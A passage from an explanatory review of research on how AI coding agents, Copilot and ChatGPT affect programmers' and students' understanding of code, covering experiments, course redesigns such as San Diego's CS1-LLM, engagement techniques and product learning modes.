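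The result therefore only weakly supports the idea that students still understand some of a program after delegating the coding to AI. Each student answered at most three change questions, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 18 points against the agent users to 16 points in their favour. If the result holds up, it would show that experienced students can still reason about code in front of them after using an agent, but not that they learned to do so by using one. A harder test would be to hide the code and ask students which parts of the program would have to change to allow a third player.

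### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a win for occupying all four corners, red and blue symbols, and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot this time, and the former agent users had five minutes to get used to it.

The two groups did about equally well. After adjusting for background knowledge, the former agent users scored 3.8 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. That may seem odd, given how much less they understood. Balepur and colleagues explain it with a model that splits the effect of using the agent into separate routes:

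| Route from using the agent to the extension score | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Better starting code | +17.7 |
| Weaker understanding of the code | −20.4 |
| Everything else | +6.5 |
| Total | +3.8 |

Each of the first two effects is the product of two estimates. Agent users scored roughly 17 points lower on comprehension, and each point of comprehension was associated with a little over one point on the extension task, which gives a loss of about 20 points. The gain from better starting code is calculated the same way. Part of that gain comes from the marking scheme, because six of the 12 rules failed automatically if the extended game still had no way to place symbols or detect a win. Someone who hadn't finished the first game had to add those features before earning any of the six marks.

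The model is plausible, but the experiment randomised only which tool students used, not how well they understood their code. Students with high comprehension scores may have been better programmers in ways that a 12-question quiz didn't measure, in which case the model would overestimate the harm from weak understanding.

Someone who only wants working software might reasonably care about the overall result and not how it came about. These students were no worse off after losing access to the agent, because it had left them with a better program. But the game was small and the new features were simple. Better starting code is a one-time advantage, while not understanding a program may make every change by hand harder. The experiment had only one extension task, so it can't show whether that difficulty would eventually outweigh the advantage.

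### Prompting and reviewing habits

The researchers also looked at how the 27 agent users worked. Many students had several of these habits, so the same person can appear in more than one row.

| Habit | Students | Average comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| *Prompting* | | |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 64% |
| Copied the task's requirements into the prompt | 25 | 65% |
| Asked for fixes to earlier mistakes | 5 | 69% |
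| Named particular pieces of code in the prompt | 9 | 74% |
| *Reviewing* | | |
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 62% |
| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66% |
| Accepted all edits with one click | 20 | 66% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 78% |

Balepur and colleagues emphasise the low score, 65%, of students who copied requirements. That score is close to the average for the whole group because 25 of the 27 students copied requirements at least once. A separate regression, based on how often each student used each kind of prompt, is more informative. In that regression, a larger share of copied prompts was associated with lower comprehension than a larger share of prompts that named pieces of code.

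Asking for explanations wasn't associated with high scores here, whereas the two Trio participants who asked questions about generated code did best. Both groups are tiny, and asking the AI to explain the whole project at the start is quite different from asking about code it has just written.

Even the students who accepted edits file by file scored below the chatbot users' average of about 84%. They had done better than most on the background quiz, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain their lower scores. The researchers conclude that the current ways of reviewing an agent's edits may never replace writing code. That is a strong conclusion to draw from seven people, since a gap of six points could easily be chance. The students may also have accepted files without reading them carefully.

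The students recognised that they understood less with the agent, but many liked it anyway. One wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." When asked what they would want for future tasks, even the chatbot users rated an agent 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. The students were split on whether understanding mattered. Two felt no need to review the agent's changes because they could preview the website, while another wished the agent had helped them understand where the code belonged.

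### Copilot in an unfamiliar codebase

Zic-zac-zoe was a new program, but professional programmers often change programs that other people wrote. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two features to a sports web application of about 3,800 lines. They added the first without AI and the second with Copilot, which could suggest code as they typed or answer questions in a chat. After adding each feature, they took a test on how the application worked.

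With Copilot, students finished the first part of the task in about ten and a half minutes, compared with 21 minutes without it, and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but got a third of the marks for comprehension.

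All the students worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they began using Copilot. Qiao and colleagues argue that this familiarity should have raised scores with Copilot, which makes the lack of improvement more significant. But students took the second test near the end of a session of almost two hours, and tiredness could have lowered their scores. With 15 people, the study could also have missed a small or moderate effect. The study is stronger evidence that working code doesn't guarantee understanding than that Copilot has no effect on understanding.

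Some questions resembled the change questions about zic-zac-zoe, asking how the application would behave if someone removed a block of code. Students got 50% of the marks with Copilot and 57% without, again no clear difference. Among students whose test results improved most with Copilot, marks on these questions tended to fall the most. However, this pattern was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having looked for it in five categories of question.

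The eight Copilot students with the highest comprehension switched from writing code to looking over code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's replies, while the others spent 24%. Switching between writing and checking may help people understand a program, but people who already understand it may also find checking easier. In the zic-zac-zoe experiment, students who changed the agent's edits by hand or rejected them understood no more than those who accepted everything at once.

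### Code built with an ordinary chat assistant

The bug-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues is a useful comparison because its chat assistant was allowed to write solutions. People found somewhat fewer of the planted bugs in code they had produced with the assistant than in code they had written by hand, but more than in code they had never seen. After adjusting for differences in skill and task, the researchers estimated that finding one bug took 42 seconds in AI-assisted code, 33 in handwritten code and 87 in unseen code.

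By that measure, building code with a chat assistant gave people about five-sixths of the advantage of writing it themselves. By the share of bugs found, it gave them about three-fifths. The claim that they understood the code nearly as well as their own therefore fits the results for speed but somewhat overstates those for accuracy. The difference in time between handwritten and AI-assisted code was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043).

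The assistant's weaknesses may have helped people understand the code. It ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. When the researchers tested it ten times with only the description of one of the three tasks, its first attempt failed every time. Participants with that task had to find out what was wrong, then ask again or fix it themselves. A stronger model would have spared them this work, and they might have learned less about the code.

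People had some sense of what they didn't know. Of the 33 who rated their understanding, 12 gave their handwritten code a higher rating than the AI-assisted code, three did the reverse and 18 rated them the same. Higher ratings went with faster bug finding, and zic-zac-zoe students with higher ratings also tended to score higher. But this awareness didn't lead to more checking. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how people tested the two pieces of code, and ten admitted they had only glanced over what the AI wrote.

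The larger gap in the zic-zac-zoe experiment doesn't show that agents harm understanding more than chat assistants do. Those students answered questions mostly from memory, while the people looking for bugs had the code in front of them. The zic-zac-zoe experiment also compared the agent with a chatbot that made people write the code themselves. A fairer experiment would give one group an agent and another a chat assistant that writes complete solutions, and ask both the same questions.

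### Reading the code or checking the app

*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared what students did with an agent and with a chat assistant, but did not measure what they understood. Eleven students each worked for 20 minutes with Copilot's chat and 20 minutes with the agent in Cursor, a code editor. They used one tool on a project of their own and the other on an unfamiliar web application. The researchers recorded what each student looked at between prompts.

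| Share of these intervals in which students... | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read code in their own project | 73% | 29% |
| Read code in the unfamiliar application | 62% | 34% |
| Looked at the running app, in either project | 47% | 83% |

After reading the chat assistant's reply, students usually went to the code. After prompting the agent, they most often went straight to the running app without looking at the code or the agent's description of its changes. When working on their own projects, students asked how the code worked in 24% of their chat prompts and in none of their agent prompts.

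Part of the reason is that someone who gets code from a chat assistant has to open the right file and find where the code belongs, and sees some of the surrounding program on the way. Having to find a place for the code might help people learn, though retyping the assistant's code didn't seem to help in the Trio trial.

This could explain why the zic-zac-zoe agent users understood less, but that is a guess, because Schutz and colleagues didn't test comprehension. Checking the app is also a sensible way to find many faults. For example, a player soon notices if the game gives someone three symbols in a turn. But a shop owner who watches a $20 payment go through doesn't learn what the program does when a payment times out.

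The students also wore headsets that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG). The researchers estimated mental load from the ratio between two kinds of brain wave. On students' own projects, this ratio was about 2.6 times its resting level with the agent and about twice its resting level with chat. It was also higher with the agent on the unfamiliar application. Based on a different EEG signal, students seemed less invested in the outcome when the agent made the changes. The researchers did not test these results statistically, because the headset is noisy and only three students had usable recordings from working with the agent on their own project.

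Other evidence suggests that agents make the work feel easier. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) had 24 developers work on an existing program with Copilot's question-and-answer mode or its agent mode. The agent cut the average time by 62% and the workload developers reported by 57%, but their code was not significantly more correct. The two findings on effort are compatible. The EEG sessions lasted 20 minutes with either tool, while these developers could stop once they had finished, so using an agent could take more effort per minute but less in total.

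## What beginners remember of programs written with ChatGPT

The people in the Trio and zic-zac-zoe experiments already knew how to program. Beginners may have more to lose by delegating, because they are still learning what a loop or a function is. In September 2026, Bergh and colleagues at the University of New South Wales published an experiment on beginners, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*. They gave first-year computer science students three short tasks in C and analysed the results of 55, of whom 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off.

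Each task was a small program with one unfinished function. Students had 30 minutes for all three tasks, and automated tests marked the code. The students then answered ten open questions without seeing their code, and answered the same ten again 48 hours later. Three markers, who didn't know which tool a student had used, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points.

| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
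| Coding tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The gap in recall was 0.71 standard deviations at first and 0.77 two days later, about the same size as in the Trio trial's immediate quiz.

ChatGPT users' scores fell two percentage points over the 48 hours and the others' fell one, a difference that could easily be chance. The ChatGPT users therefore seem to have learned less during the session rather than forgotten faster. Neither group forgot much, perhaps because answering the questions the first time helped them remember the answers.

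The first question was whether students could recall a line of their own code. Right after programming, 85% of the web-search group could do so accurately, compared with 48% of ChatGPT users. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%. Accurate recall fell more in the web-search group, but the students whose recall slipped could still remember part of a line. The share who could recall nothing rose from 24% to 41% among ChatGPT users and stayed at 4%, or one student, in the web-search group.

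### Concepts and details in one score

Bergh and colleagues describe the ten questions as a mixture of general programming concepts, edge cases and details of the submitted solutions. One question tested memory of a line of code, which is only an implementation detail, so the other nine matter more here.

Suppose one task had been to write a function that finds the largest number in an array, C's version of a list. A question about a concept might be why the function needs the array's length as well as the array. (In C, a function that receives an array can't tell how long it is.) A question about a detail might be what the student's own function did with an empty array. A student who used ChatGPT could easily answer the first question but not the second.

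Bergh and colleagues report a separate result only for the line of code. They don't score the concept and detail questions separately, so the study cannot show which kind of knowledge the ChatGPT users lacked.

The line-of-code question accounted for about a quarter of the gap between the groups on the immediate test, though it was worth only a tenth of the points. Counting 2 points for accurate recall and 1 for partial recall, the web-search group averaged about 1.8 on it and the ChatGPT users about 1.2, while the gap on the whole test was about 2.4 points out of 20. On the other nine questions, the web-search group still scored about ten percentage points higher, a difference that could have come from concepts, edge cases or other details.

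### Time with the code

The web-search group spent an average of 24 minutes on the tasks, and the ChatGPT users spent 16. On the third and hardest task, the averages were 11.4 and 5.9 minutes, and three ChatGPT users finished it in under a minute. The web-search group may have remembered more just because they looked at the code for longer. Bergh and colleagues say that their data can't separate the effect of time from the effect of depth of engagement.

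Goedecke argued about the Trio trial that people who learn less from each task may get through more tasks. That argument looks stronger here. ChatGPT users recalled 77% as much as the other group in 68% of the time, and they might have caught up if they had spent the eight minutes they saved on another exercise. But some questions covered general concepts that students could have known before the session. Counting only what they learned during it would probably make the comparison worse for ChatGPT.

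The ChatGPT group's average also combines students who worked in two ways. Fifteen of the 29 pasted in the instructions or the starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. If most of the loss in recall was among the 15 who pasted, the average understates the loss from having ChatGPT write all the code. Bergh and colleagues don't compare the two subgroups' recall scores. Since students chose how to work, comparing them would have the same weakness as comparing the six patterns in the Trio trial.

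One student told ChatGPT to reply with questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation was repetitive and contradictory, and the student ran out of time on the second task. This is a single case with an older model, but it shows that asking ChatGPT to act as a tutor doesn't always work.

### Children who changed the code by hand

An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023), found no such loss among younger beginners. For three weeks, 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never written code as text studied basic Python. About half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned a typed description into code. Codex is now obsolete, but it could solve 41 of the course's 45 code-writing tasks from their descriptions alone, so a better model wouldn't have changed the experiment much.

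During the lessons, the Codex group scored 80% on the writing tasks and the others scored 44%. Everyone then took two tests without AI, one the day after the lessons ended and one a week later.

| Test without AI | Codex group | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, next day | 61% | 63% |
| Changing code, next day | 60% | 59% |
| Multiple choice, next day | 49% | 42% |
| Writing code, a week later | 59% | 50% |
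| Changing code, a week later | 48% | 35% |
| Multiple choice, a week later | 44% | 35% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With groups of 33 and 36 learners, the experiment could have missed a small loss, but probably not one as large as the gap in recall that Bergh and colleagues found. On the writing test a week later, a standard approximation rules out a loss of more than about 0.2 standard deviations.

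Like Heid's calculus students, however, the Codex group did plenty of work by hand before the test. In the writing tasks, learners could paste a description into Codex, and they submitted the generated code unchanged in about half of the tasks where they used it. But after each writing task, they had to change the finished program by hand, without Codex, which meant working out which part to alter. Instructors also read every submission and sent back the wrong ones with comments.

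Learners in the group without AI who got stuck on a code-writing task could skip it after a few minutes, and then received a correct solution to modify. Some of them therefore modified code they hadn't written, as the AI group did, which would make the two groups' scores more alike.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues also tested skills, while Bergh and colleagues tested memory of particular tasks, so the two results are compatible. The 2023 experiment is better evidence on whether people can learn concepts while AI writes the code.

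Its most interesting finding for that question is that the benefit of Codex may have depended on what learners already knew. Before starting Python, everyone had an hour's lesson in Scratch, a language in which people build programs by snapping blocks together, and then took a test on ideas such as conditions and loops. In the top half on that test, learners who had used Codex scored 86% on writing Python a week after the course, compared with 63% for those who hadn't. In the bottom half, Codex users scored 34% and the others 36%. Because the learners met the ideas before Python, the result fits the advice to learn concepts first and let AI help with the code. But the researchers compared many pairs of scores in groups of fewer than 20, and a high Scratch score could also reflect general ability.

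### Functions and structures

Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver (2025), in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming*, reported mixed effects on concepts among 27 students in a first course in C. In a counterbalanced design, each group used ChatGPT for one assignment and worked without it for the other. The first assignment covered functions and the second covered structures, which group related values such as a book's title, author and price. ChatGPT saved a lot of time, with students finishing the first assignment in about 8 minutes instead of 40.

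The paper's opening summary says that ChatGPT users understood functions less well and structures better. The detailed results don't support the claim about functions. On a five-question quiz after the functions assignment, ChatGPT users gave 40 correct answers in total and the other group gave 34, with no significant difference between their scores. The ChatGPT group was ahead only because 12 of its members, and nobody in the other group, correctly answered a question about what functions are for. Without that question, it would have been behind by 28 to 34.

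Even that one large difference may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. In a survey before the assignment, 92% of the ChatGPT group already had a correct view of the concept, compared with 20% of the other group. The groups were course sections that students had chosen themselves, so nothing ensured that the two groups started out equal.

ChatGPT users gave 20 correct answers about structures, and the others gave 14. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the groups did not differ clearly on any single question. The paper is also inconsistent about code quality. According to the text, ChatGPT users wrote better code for the structures assignment, but in the table of average marks they scored lower in four of five categories. It would be unwise to conclude from this study that ChatGPT is bad for learning about functions or good for learning about structures.

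### Asking for solutions or for explanations

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) provides more careful evidence on how students use AI. It reports two laboratory experiments at a German university, in which students with little or no experience of Python had 45 minutes to work through 24 short lessons. Each lesson explained a topic, gave an example and set an exercise. Half the students had a chat window with a ChatGPT model that could solve every exercise. Everyone took a 20-question test before the lessons and another afterwards, without AI. They earned one euro for each correct answer in the second test, so unlike the Trio participants, they had a financial reason to learn.

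In the first experiment, with 107 students, those with ChatGPT improved by 5.4 questions and those without it by 4.8, which is not a significant difference. The researchers then noticed that the laboratory's computers had been blocking copy and paste, so students who wanted a solution from ChatGPT had to type in the exercise and retype the answer, and some made mistakes. A second experiment, with 69 students, allowed copying and pasting. The improvements were 5.0 and 4.2 questions, again not a significant difference.

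Copying and pasting did change what students asked for. The average number of messages rose from about 4.5 to 7.7, and the share that asked for solutions rose from 42% to 64%. Students asked for explanations about as often as before. In the second experiment, 42% of requests for solutions came from students who hadn't yet tried the exercise.

Lehmann and colleagues then looked at whether students had covered more topics but understood each one less. In the second experiment, ChatGPT users did complete more exercises than students without it, by about 2.6 after adjusting for background. But their understanding of each topic was not significantly worse. The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from comparing ChatGPT users who could paste with ChatGPT users in the first experiment who couldn't:

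- Those who could paste completed 1.7 more exercises. Each extra exercise went with about 0.67 more correct answers on the final test, a gain of about 1.2.
- Among students who had completed the same number of exercises, those who could paste got 1.4 fewer answers right.

The two effects almost cancel, leaving a loss of about a quarter of a question, which could be due to chance. The researchers describe the first effect as covering more topics and the second as understanding each topic less.

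The second effect may have a simpler explanation. The researchers couldn't observe understanding directly, so they compared the test scores of students who had completed the same number of exercises. An exercise counted as complete even if ChatGPT had solved it. Suppose two students each complete 18 exercises, but one pastes in ChatGPT's solutions to four of them and learns nothing from those four. That student will probably score lower on the test, and the researchers would interpret that as a weaker understanding of every topic, even if the student understands the other 14 exercises well. This could be better news for students, because they would lose only what they could have learned from the exercises they delegated.

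Among students who completed the same number of exercises, each request for an explanation was associated with a test score 0.25 questions higher, and each request for a solution with a score 0.3 questions lower. However, explanations made no difference to the total score. Students who stop to ask questions may get through fewer exercises, which would offset what they gain. Students also chose what to ask, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious and would have done well anyway.

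Lehmann and colleagues found a clearer loss outside the laboratory. They compared 113 students' answers in real programming courses with ChatGPT's solutions. The more a student's earlier answers resembled ChatGPT's, the lower the student's later grades. To check that this wasn't just weaker students copying more, they used ChatGPT outages, which forced some students to answer a question themselves for reasons unrelated to their ability. In that analysis, each additional answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered the grade on each later question by 0.06, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. A course lasts much longer than 45 minutes, so students have time to fall behind. They also have time to cover every topic, so finishing exercises faster helps them less.

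As in the Scratch comparison, students who started with more knowledge gained more from AI. With the two experiments combined, ChatGPT users who scored in the top half on the first test got about 2.6 more questions right on the final test than similar students without it. Those in the bottom half gained nothing from using it. Almost all of these students were beginners, so the top half had only a small head start.

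ChatGPT users also overestimated how much they had learned. They rated their progress about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than students who had improved by the same amount without it. Beginners may therefore not notice when they delegate too much.

### Tracing, explaining and writing code

One question in the quiz on structures defeated every student, with or without ChatGPT. It asked what this C code prints:

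```
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++);
    printf("%d", i);
```

The program prints 10 once, although it looks as if it prints the numbers from 0 to 9. The semicolon at the end of the first line ends the loop, so the program counts to 10 before it prints anything. To see this, a student has to trace the code, working through it step by step and keeping track of each value.

Long before ChatGPT, researchers wondered whether beginners must be able to trace code before they can explain or write it. Many students were finishing their first course unable to write simple programs. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) describes how an international group led by Raymond Lister tested whether such students could at least read code. About a quarter did no better than guessing. Lister and others later asked students and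 their teachers to explain a piece of code in plain English. Some students correctly described each line but not what the lines did together, while the teachers almost always summarised the code's purpose.

Lopez and colleagues analysed an exam that 38 students took after one semester of Java. The students had to trace this code, shown here with simpler names:

```
int result = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < numbers.length; i++) {
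    if (numbers[i] > result) {
        result = numbers[i];
    }
}
return result;
```

For the list 20, −10, 6, −2, 0, `result` starts at 0, becomes 20 at the first number and never changes again. Tracing the code for the list −3, −8 reveals a fault. Neither number is greater than 0, so the code returns 0, which isn't in the list. Someone asked to explain the code would probably say that it finds the largest number in the list, which is roughly right but leaves out this fault. Students averaged 32% on tracing this code for two lists.

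Over the whole exam, students who were better at tracing loops tended to be better at writing code (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation between explaining and writing was 0.56. Tracing and explaining together accounted for 46% of the variation in writing scores. Another group had suggested that students who get less than half their tracing questions right are not ready to explain what code does as a whole. Lopez and colleagues drew the skills as a hierarchy, with knowledge of basic terms at the bottom, tracing and explaining in the middle and writing at the top. *Further evidence of a relationship between explaining, tracing and writing skills* (Lister, 2009) reported a replication.

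If the hierarchy is right, students who accept AI-written code without tracing it will struggle to explain it, however many summaries they read. But a correlation between tracing and explaining can't establish the hierarchy. Students who practise more get better at both, so the two would rise together even if neither helped the other. Explaining could also help with tracing, since someone who recognises a familiar pattern, such as a loop that adds up a list, can explain the code first and then trace it easily. And if an exam has easy tracing questions and hard explaining questions, few students will pass the explaining questions and fail the tracing ones, even if explaining doesn't depend on tracing. Lopez and colleagues tried to allow for general ability by adjusting for marks on an essay question, a rough measure, and warned readers not to take the arrows in their diagram as evidence of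 causes.

A much larger study, *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022), analysed four exams in a Python course with more than 600 students. It compared 151 possible arrangements of four skills, all with writing last: putting lines of code in order, tracing, explaining and writing. The original hierarchy, in simplified form, ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th for fit on the four exams. Several arrangements fitted equally well on some exams, and none was among the best on more than one exam. The skills were so closely related that measuring them at a single point in time couldn't show which depended on which.

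To find out, researchers would have to change what students practise. Fowler and colleagues suggest randomly assigning students to learn the skills in different orders. They also cite a study by Kumar in which students wrote code, practised tracing and then wrote code again. The students improved mainly in syntax, which is the least useful improvement for people who plan to have AI write their code, because AI already gets the syntax right.

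Students can still trace a program by hand when an AI wrote it. Researchers could give every student the same AI-written programs, have half of the students, chosen at random, trace them by hand, and then ask everyone to explain a new program. If the students who had traced did better, beginners could let AI write the code and still practise a skill that helps them understand it.

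## Courses and tools that keep the learner at work on AI-written code

In autumn 2023, instructors at the University of California San Diego rebuilt their introductory programming course around reading, explaining and testing code, and let students use Copilot from the first week. About 550 students took the course, and roughly two-thirds weren't computing majors.

### San Diego's course with Copilot from the start

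*CS1-LLM* (Vadaparty, Padala and colleagues, 2024) describes a redesigned introductory programming course. The instructors had previously spent several weeks teaching Python syntax, but now relied on Copilot for much of that and put less emphasis on writing code from scratch. For the first four weeks, students learned to read, trace and explain code. In the other six, they worked on data analysis, images and games, and practised breaking a large problem into functions small enough for Copilot to write. They also spent more time on testing and debugging. In lectures, the instructors showed wrong answers from Copilot and asked students to find the mistake or write a test that would expose it.

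The textbook was *Learn AI-Assisted Python Programming* by Leo Porter and Daniel Zingaro, who both helped redesign the course. Students used Copilot to build three open-ended projects that the instructors considered well beyond what they would normally expect of beginners. With each project, students handed in a diagram of its functions and a five-minute video, at least three minutes of which had to explain how one function worked. San Diego's students also wrote small programs without Copilot throughout the course, whereas Heid's calculus students practised by hand only at the end.

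The final exam had three parts. In the first, worth 70%, students traced, explained, tested and debugged code, and put scrambled lines in order. In the second, worth 15%, they wrote four programs without Copilot. In the third, also worth 15%, they solved one large problem with it. One version of this problem was a simple spell checker, which had to return every correctly spelled word that differed from a given word by one added, removed or changed letter. Students also took four quizzes, mostly without Copilot, so about half of the course grade depended on what they could do without AI.

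*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared San Diego students' answers to seven exam questions with international averages from before these tools existed. The students did about as well on most questions, and about 11% better at explaining in words what a loop was for. The researchers suggest that students may have benefited from writing prompts and checking the results. But the study had no control group, San Diego's students may have been stronger than average to begin with, and their markers may have graded written explanations more generously.

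All seven questions tested reading. Vadaparty and colleagues give only anecdotal evidence about writing code from scratch, saying that students did slightly worse at it than in earlier years. The course is therefore modest evidence that beginners can learn to read code while AI writes much of it, and that they may end up somewhat less able to write it themselves.

In the end-of-term survey, 59% of students said Copilot had helped them learn programming concepts. A quarter felt they relied on it too much, and one wrote, "I struggle to code without Copilot." The instructors had said that students could use Copilot if they got stuck on homework, and some ended up using it heavily. They now recommend having students write small programs alone before they start using AI, and labelling each exercise to show whether students should use it.

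Project marks showed little about what students understood. After adjusting for other characteristics, Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander students scored about eight points lower than others on exams, and students with programming experience scored about three points higher. Neither gap was significant on the projects. Vadaparty and colleagues see this as a promising sign that projects with AI can reduce inequality. But they note that most project marks were near the maximum, so Copilot may have hidden differences in knowledge, as the agent did in the zic-zac-zoe experiment.

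### Weekly interviews about the code

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an instructor at Utah State University kept the aims of a traditional course but changed how staff checked homework. In autumn 2025, 96 students could use AI on assignments without restriction. Within 48 hours of each deadline, they had to spend 15 minutes with a teaching assistant or the instructor, explaining their program and why they had written it that way. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment's grade, and anyone who missed it got zero for the whole assignment.

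Students in 2025 took the same two multiple-choice exams as students in 2023 and 2024, when the instructor banned AI from assignments. On the first exam, the 2025 class scored about two percentage points higher than either earlier class. On the second, it scored about the same as the 2023 class and two points higher than the 2024 class. None of these differences was statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that scores didn't noticeably fall, although Fowles and colleagues write in their introduction that the new course enhances understanding.

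The interviews may not be the reason, because the instructor also moved lectures to video and used class time for exercises. The earlier ban may not have worked well either. Pasted text made up 61% of the characters that students entered in 2024 and 68% in 2025. The researchers counted any insertion of more than two characters as a paste, so these figures don't measure AI use directly. Still, the comparison could be between students who used a lot of AI and students who used slightly more.

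Interviewing 96 students for 15 minutes each takes 24 hours a week, or a little over two hours for each of the 11 assistants. About 90% of students said the interviews motivated them to understand their code better.

### Seven ways to slow people down

Software can also make people think about code before they use it. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, built seven ways of doing this:

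| Technique | What the learner has to do |
|---|---|
| Guided write-over | Type over each line while reading what it does |
| Solve code puzzle | Put scrambled lines back in order |
| Verify and review | Find and fix three or four planted errors |
| Interactive pseudocode | Turn an outline of the solution into code |
| Explain before usage | Answer questions about parts of the code |
| Lead and reveal | Choose the next step before seeing the line that does it |
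| Trace and predict | Step through the code and predict values |

The researchers tested them on 82 students from a data structures course, split into eight groups of ten or eleven. One group received only the code and an explanation. All the students worked through four tasks with AI and then wrote two similar programs without it.

Students who had only received the code averaged 31.5% on those two programs. Those who had used lead and reveal averaged 58.3%, and the code puzzle and trace-and-predict groups each averaged 54.1%. The groups were small and scores varied widely within them, and none of the seven techniques had a statistically significant effect. The p-value for lead and reveal was 0.058, above the threshold of 0.007 that the researchers had set because they were making seven comparisons.

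The researchers then improved lead-and-reveal and trace-and-predict. They had 42 other students use both techniques, and also gave them code with an explanation but no required work. This time, students had to fill in missing lines of code without AI.

| Technique | Average time with AI | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code and explanation only | 8 min | 57.6% |
| Lead and reveal | 14 min | 55.0% |
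| Trace and predict | 21 min | 64.3% |

The differences in score were again not significant, and lead and reveal now came last. The researchers still call it the most effective technique, partly because students' confidence matched their later scores better after using it. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.16 for code and explanation only, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

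The two studies therefore don't establish that any of the techniques improves learning. Their evidence on time is much clearer. Lead and reveal took 1.8 times as long as receiving the code, and trace and predict took 2.7 times as long.

### Four questions about one short function

A learner can combine several of these techniques without special software. Suppose an AI has written this Python function for the shop owner, who wants to know which item sells best:

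```
def top_seller(sales):
    totals = {}
    for item, quantity in sales:
        totals[item] = totals.get(item, 0) + quantity
    return max(totals, key=totals.get)
```

The function takes a list of sales, each with an item and a quantity. It adds up the quantities for each item, and the last line returns the item with the highest total.

The first step tests tracing by having the learner predict what the function returns for three sales: 3 mugs, 4 plates and 2 mugs. The answer is "mug", because mugs total 5 and plates total 4. Someone who answers "plate" has probably looked for the largest single sale.

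Next, the learner explains the line that begins `totals[item] =`. The answer "It adds the quantity to the total" is correct but doesn't explain the `0`. When an item first appears it has no total, so the function starts from zero. Explaining the `0` tests whether the learner knows why each part of the line is there. In the zic-zac-zoe experiment, people who used an agent did badly on similar questions about what a snippet was for.

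The owner then asks for every item that ties for first place, but the function returns only the one that appeared first. Before asking an AI for new code, the learner explains what has to change. The function should return a list, even for one item, and any code that expects a single name will need to change too. The learner should also decide what happens when there are no sales, because the current function crashes. This step tests whether the learner can turn a request into a specification and foresee its consequences. It needs very little syntax, so it comes closest to testing the concepts that people hope to keep when AI writes their code.

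Finally, a teacher or an AI plants a fault in the original function:

```
def top_seller(sales):
    for item, quantity in sales:
        totals = {}
        totals[item] = totals.get(item, 0) + quantity
    return max(totals, key=totals.get)
```

The totals now reset with every sale, so the function always returns the last item sold. For the three sales in the first step, it still returns the correct answer, "mug". The learner has to find sales that give a wrong answer, such as 5 mugs followed by 1 plate, and explain why. This tests debugging, including whether the learner realises that one correct result proves very little.

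The last step needs some care, because six of the eleven students who had to find planted errors in the first study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues said the errors confused them. One planted error, with a hint available, is probably enough for a beginner. A current AI model could also answer all four questions, so the exercise only works if the learner answers them before asking one.

### Learning modes in coding products

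Some companies now offer settings that tell their assistants to leave part of the code to the user. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes a Learning style for Claude Code, in which Claude writes the routine code but leaves a few lines for the user wherever there is a design decision, such as how to handle errors. Claude marks the place, explains what to consider and waits. In the shop's payment program, the owner might have to write the lines that decide what happens after a timeout, and would at least learn that there was a decision to make. But Claude has to recognise the decision first, and Anthropic notes that nothing enforces a style's instructions.

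Other products concentrate on explaining:

- Shumway and LaPresta (2026), in *Introducing Learn Mode*, describe a setting in Google Colab, an online tool for writing and running Python. Its assistant gives step-by-step guidance instead of finished code.
- GitHub's *Können Copilot mir dabei helfen, das Programmieren zu erlernen?*, a German guide to learning programming with Copilot, advises beginners to turn off suggestions in the editor. It also provides instructions that tell Copilot to teach concepts without giving solutions.
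- OpenAI's *New ways to learn and teach with ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026) introduces an add-on for college students in any subject, with a guided tutor, quizzes and flashcards.

None of these announcements and guides reports a test of whether people learn more with the setting on. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, about a similar feature in ChatGPT, says research on the best ways to use AI in education is "still taking shape".

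The school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. A third group of students practised with a version of the AI that had instructions to safeguard learning. According to Kazemitabaar and colleagues' summary, these students avoided the loss that others suffered when they had to work without AI. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they learned more than students who never had AI.

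### Asking for answers or asking for hints

Learning modes are based on the assumption that hints teach people more than answers do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, though none involved code.

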